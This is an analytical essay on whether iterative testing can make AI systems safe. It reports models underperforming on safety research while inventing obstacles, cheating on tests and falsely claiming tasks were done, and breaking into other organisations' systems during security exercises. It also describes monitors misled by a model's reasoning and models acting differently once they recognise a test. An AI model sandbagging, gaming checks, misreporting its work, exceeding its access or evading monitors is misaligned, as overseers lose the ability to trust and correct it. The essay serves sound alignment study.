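One reader objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when feedback varies by degree across fields. Suppose a system is safe enough once developers have fixed 95% of its serious faults, and ordinary debugging fixes 90%. A method that fixes only half of the rest would then make the system safe enough. Wentworth replied that companies will find methods for fixing visible faults by themselves, so researchers add little by working on those faults. But he accepts that making hidden faults visible is among the most useful things researchers can do.

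### Safe tests and direct tests

The most direct test of a new drug can kill the patient, while a test in a lab dish is safe but may mislead. Charlie Griffin, who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this trade-off to AI research in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026).

Capabilities research has fairly direct and fairly safe tests. A company that wants an AI agent to make money can score it on benchmarks, then let it do real work and measure the profit. A bad agent may lose the company money or get it sued, but the company can usually try again. The most direct test of alignment in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, would be to release it and see whether it turned against them. If it did, people might not be able to correct it and repeat the test. Griffin also doubts the safer substitutes, because training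 a system to produce research that looks good to human judges may teach it only to make research look good.

Griffin offers this as a possibility and gives no measurements. He also notes that nobody can compare the speeds of alignment and capabilities research on one scale. The important question is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level.

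Drug companies move gradually from safe tests to direct ones through trial phases, and AI developers can similarly release a model with few permissions and monitor what it does. This helps if a dangerous system would misbehave in minor ways before it misbehaved badly, but much less if it would behave well until serious misbehavior could succeed. Developers also can't check their predictions against an earlier superintelligence, the way Boeing could check its predictions against earlier airliners.

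Harmless test runs also reveal little about rare failures. A model that does something disastrous once in a million uses would get through 10,000 test runs without a failure 99% of the time. Over a billion uses, it would fail about 1,000 times.

### Research that people can't check reliably

One proposal for keeping up with capabilities is to have AI agents do the alignment research. Each generation would help assess the next, and people would hand over more of the work as the agents improved. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

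Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many of these, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model implies about a much more capable one. Carlsmith's category of conceptual research overlaps with these tasks.

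Another such task is to combine many results into one estimate of the chance that the next agent is scheming. Suppose people start with an estimate of 50%, and then ten studies of the agent all find nothing wrong. If an honest agent always passes a study, a scheming one passes half the time, and the studies' errors are independent, then a scheming agent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, so the estimate falls to about 0.1%.

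Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how agents work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that lets every scheming agent pass. The estimate should be about 9%, and even a thousand more studies based on the same theory would barely lower it. People who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if each study were correct on its own terms.

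Such mistakes could also accumulate from one generation of agents to the next. If each assessment had a 5% chance of clearing an agent that was scheming, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%. Any scheming agent that was cleared would then help to assess its successor.

Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that errors by AI agents will be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model tend to share the same errors, and they can produce more research than people have time to read.

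The evidence so far is about simpler failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today. They argue from incentives that later errors will escape notice, but they don't estimate how often.

OpenAI has since found a related problem, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Its researchers noticed that, on safety tasks, GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented as either safety research or capabilities research. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. The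 company's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misaligned.

Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. He thought it might be treating the tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. Whatever the cause, the researchers could measure the loss in performance only because they had a matched version of each task and a list of correct results, which nobody has for an open research question.

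Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test possible remedies quickly. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts can judge, then see which kinds of assistance help the non-experts reach the right answer. They could also ask agents to continue a research project whose outcome is known but too recent to be in the agents' training data. As with Carlsmith's planted errors, the real questions may be harder than the test questions.

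### Studying failures before they become dangerous

Christiano accepts much of this description but thinks that alignment research has much better feedback than it implies. In late 2022 he argued that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in small experiments and measure whether a remedy worked. He was less sure about models that behave well only to get through training, but he thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study that problem in the same way if it turned out to be real.

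He reasoned that most proposed remedies rest on assumptions that researchers can test on harmless models. If a remedy requires people to understand a model's internal workings, researchers can check now whether people understand those of existing models. If it requires that a model cannot distinguish a test from real use, they can check whether current models can. Christiano conceded that deception might not appear in a laboratory at all, and that institutions may be slow to act on a failure that has harmed nobody.

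A recent experiment supports him on reward hacking. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable training tasks they could find. They tested it in a simulation of conditions similar to those in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. Anthropic reports that this model carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

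The model still refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but complied when the researchers told it that someone would grade the result and let it see the grader. The experiment was safe and fairly quick, and it revealed a specific pattern that researchers can try to remove. But Qi and colleagues published it in August, after the real attack. Researchers could have run it earlier, so part of the delay came from not knowing which experiment to run.

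Max Harms (2025) replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. Harms imagines an AI system about as capable as a team of a thousand very clever people. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to be "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction and lets them shut it down. They watch it closely and keep improving it. Harms groups Wentworth's causes of failure into three and guesses that the project has a 25% chance of being ruined by a sudden jump in capability, a 50% chance by deception and hidden faults, and a 70% chance by confusion about what to aim for. If these are independent, the project succeeds with a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

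Harms calls this thinking aloud, and considers it reckless to build such a system at all. They disagree about whether the plan is certain to fail. The 11% also assumes that the three dangers are independent. If they tended to occur together, for example because a careless team would run into all of them, the same guesses would allow a chance of success of up to 30%.

Harms compared the system to a student learning algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay, and every good answer is some evidence that the student understands. Wentworth replied that training rewards only what a system produces, so one trained to search its own reasoning for faults might instead learn to produce convincing reports of such searches. He added that when people measure an easy substitute for something hard to measure, they usually turn out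 to be measuring something else.

Wentworth's general claim about substitutes is too strong. Wind tunnels work well as substitutes for flight because engineers keep checking the results against real flights. Doctors who relied on irregular heartbeats as a marker had no such check. So the disagreement partly depends on how closely alignment tests match the way models behave in use, which researchers can measure today.

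### Security incidents that the audits missed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

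The auditors had tried many situations, but never a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This is close to Wentworth's case of a question that nobody thought to ask. The incidents are weaker evidence about audits in general, because earlier audits had found milder forms of the same behaviour, and Anthropic found no other incidents as severe when it scanned about 481 million records of model runs.

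Feedback from real use was also slow. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August. In July, it had described three of the incidents as closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated. By September, it had re-run the models from various points in the records with altered evidence and concluded that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

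The models' written reasoning misled the automated monitoring too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the company removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 also weakens Wentworth's premise that companies will fix visible faults by themselves. The company trained two versions, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic gave the quick, clear feedback on usability more weight than the noisy alignment results and released that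 version. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

The company later built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop from Mythos 5's rate is much too large to be chance, but the gap between the two newer models could easily be. These rates don't measure how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke harm. In every harmful run, the model had written that something in the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation but had been false in the incidents.

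*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience at OpenAI with a model built for long tasks. Existing tests missed new kinds of failure that appeared when employees used the model, so the company paused access. It then built tests from those failures, and OpenAI says that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in use. This is the best evidence here that trial and error can work for alignment, though it comes from the developer. The method needs a real failure to learn from, and these failures were mild enough to allow another attempt.

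In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz argues that such a process can work if developers use each failure to find an underlying cause. If they only patch the symptoms, he expects the danger to grow as models improve.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing gets harder still when a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but warns that part of the fall may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

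Researchers can weaken a model's internal signal that it is in a test, to check whether it behaves better when it detects one. Anthropic tried this on one of its models, according to a passage from the company's documentation quoted on a forum page of the researcher Igor Ivanov. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, so the ordinary audit had made the model look somewhat better than it was. Even with the signal weakened, the model behaved better than one of Anthropic's earlier models, so the audit was still of some use.

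Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, of OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar cases from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones.

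The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that they were being tested. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61.3% of the time. The rate was 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their data, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to the real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

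OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often they would misbehave, because its error ranged from 10 to 37 points and was harder to correct than a constant error would have been.

Newer models may change their behaviour more than older ones when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a test of their behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, because the work covered one task and took a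 couple of days.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that knowledge and controlling the response are separate abilities. How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor measure of how far its results can be trusted.

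The ability to recognize tests appears to be spreading quickly among models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. OpenAI says a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify. It has begun building tests from real conversations with identifying details removed, but a model can still notice inconsistencies in the simulated parts.

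Christiano had suggested checking whether models could tell tests from real use, and the check was quick to run. All the models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished the two internally. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave as it did with real users. They could confirm that the adjustment worked only because they had trained the difference into the model themselves. But at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on an ordinary new model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.
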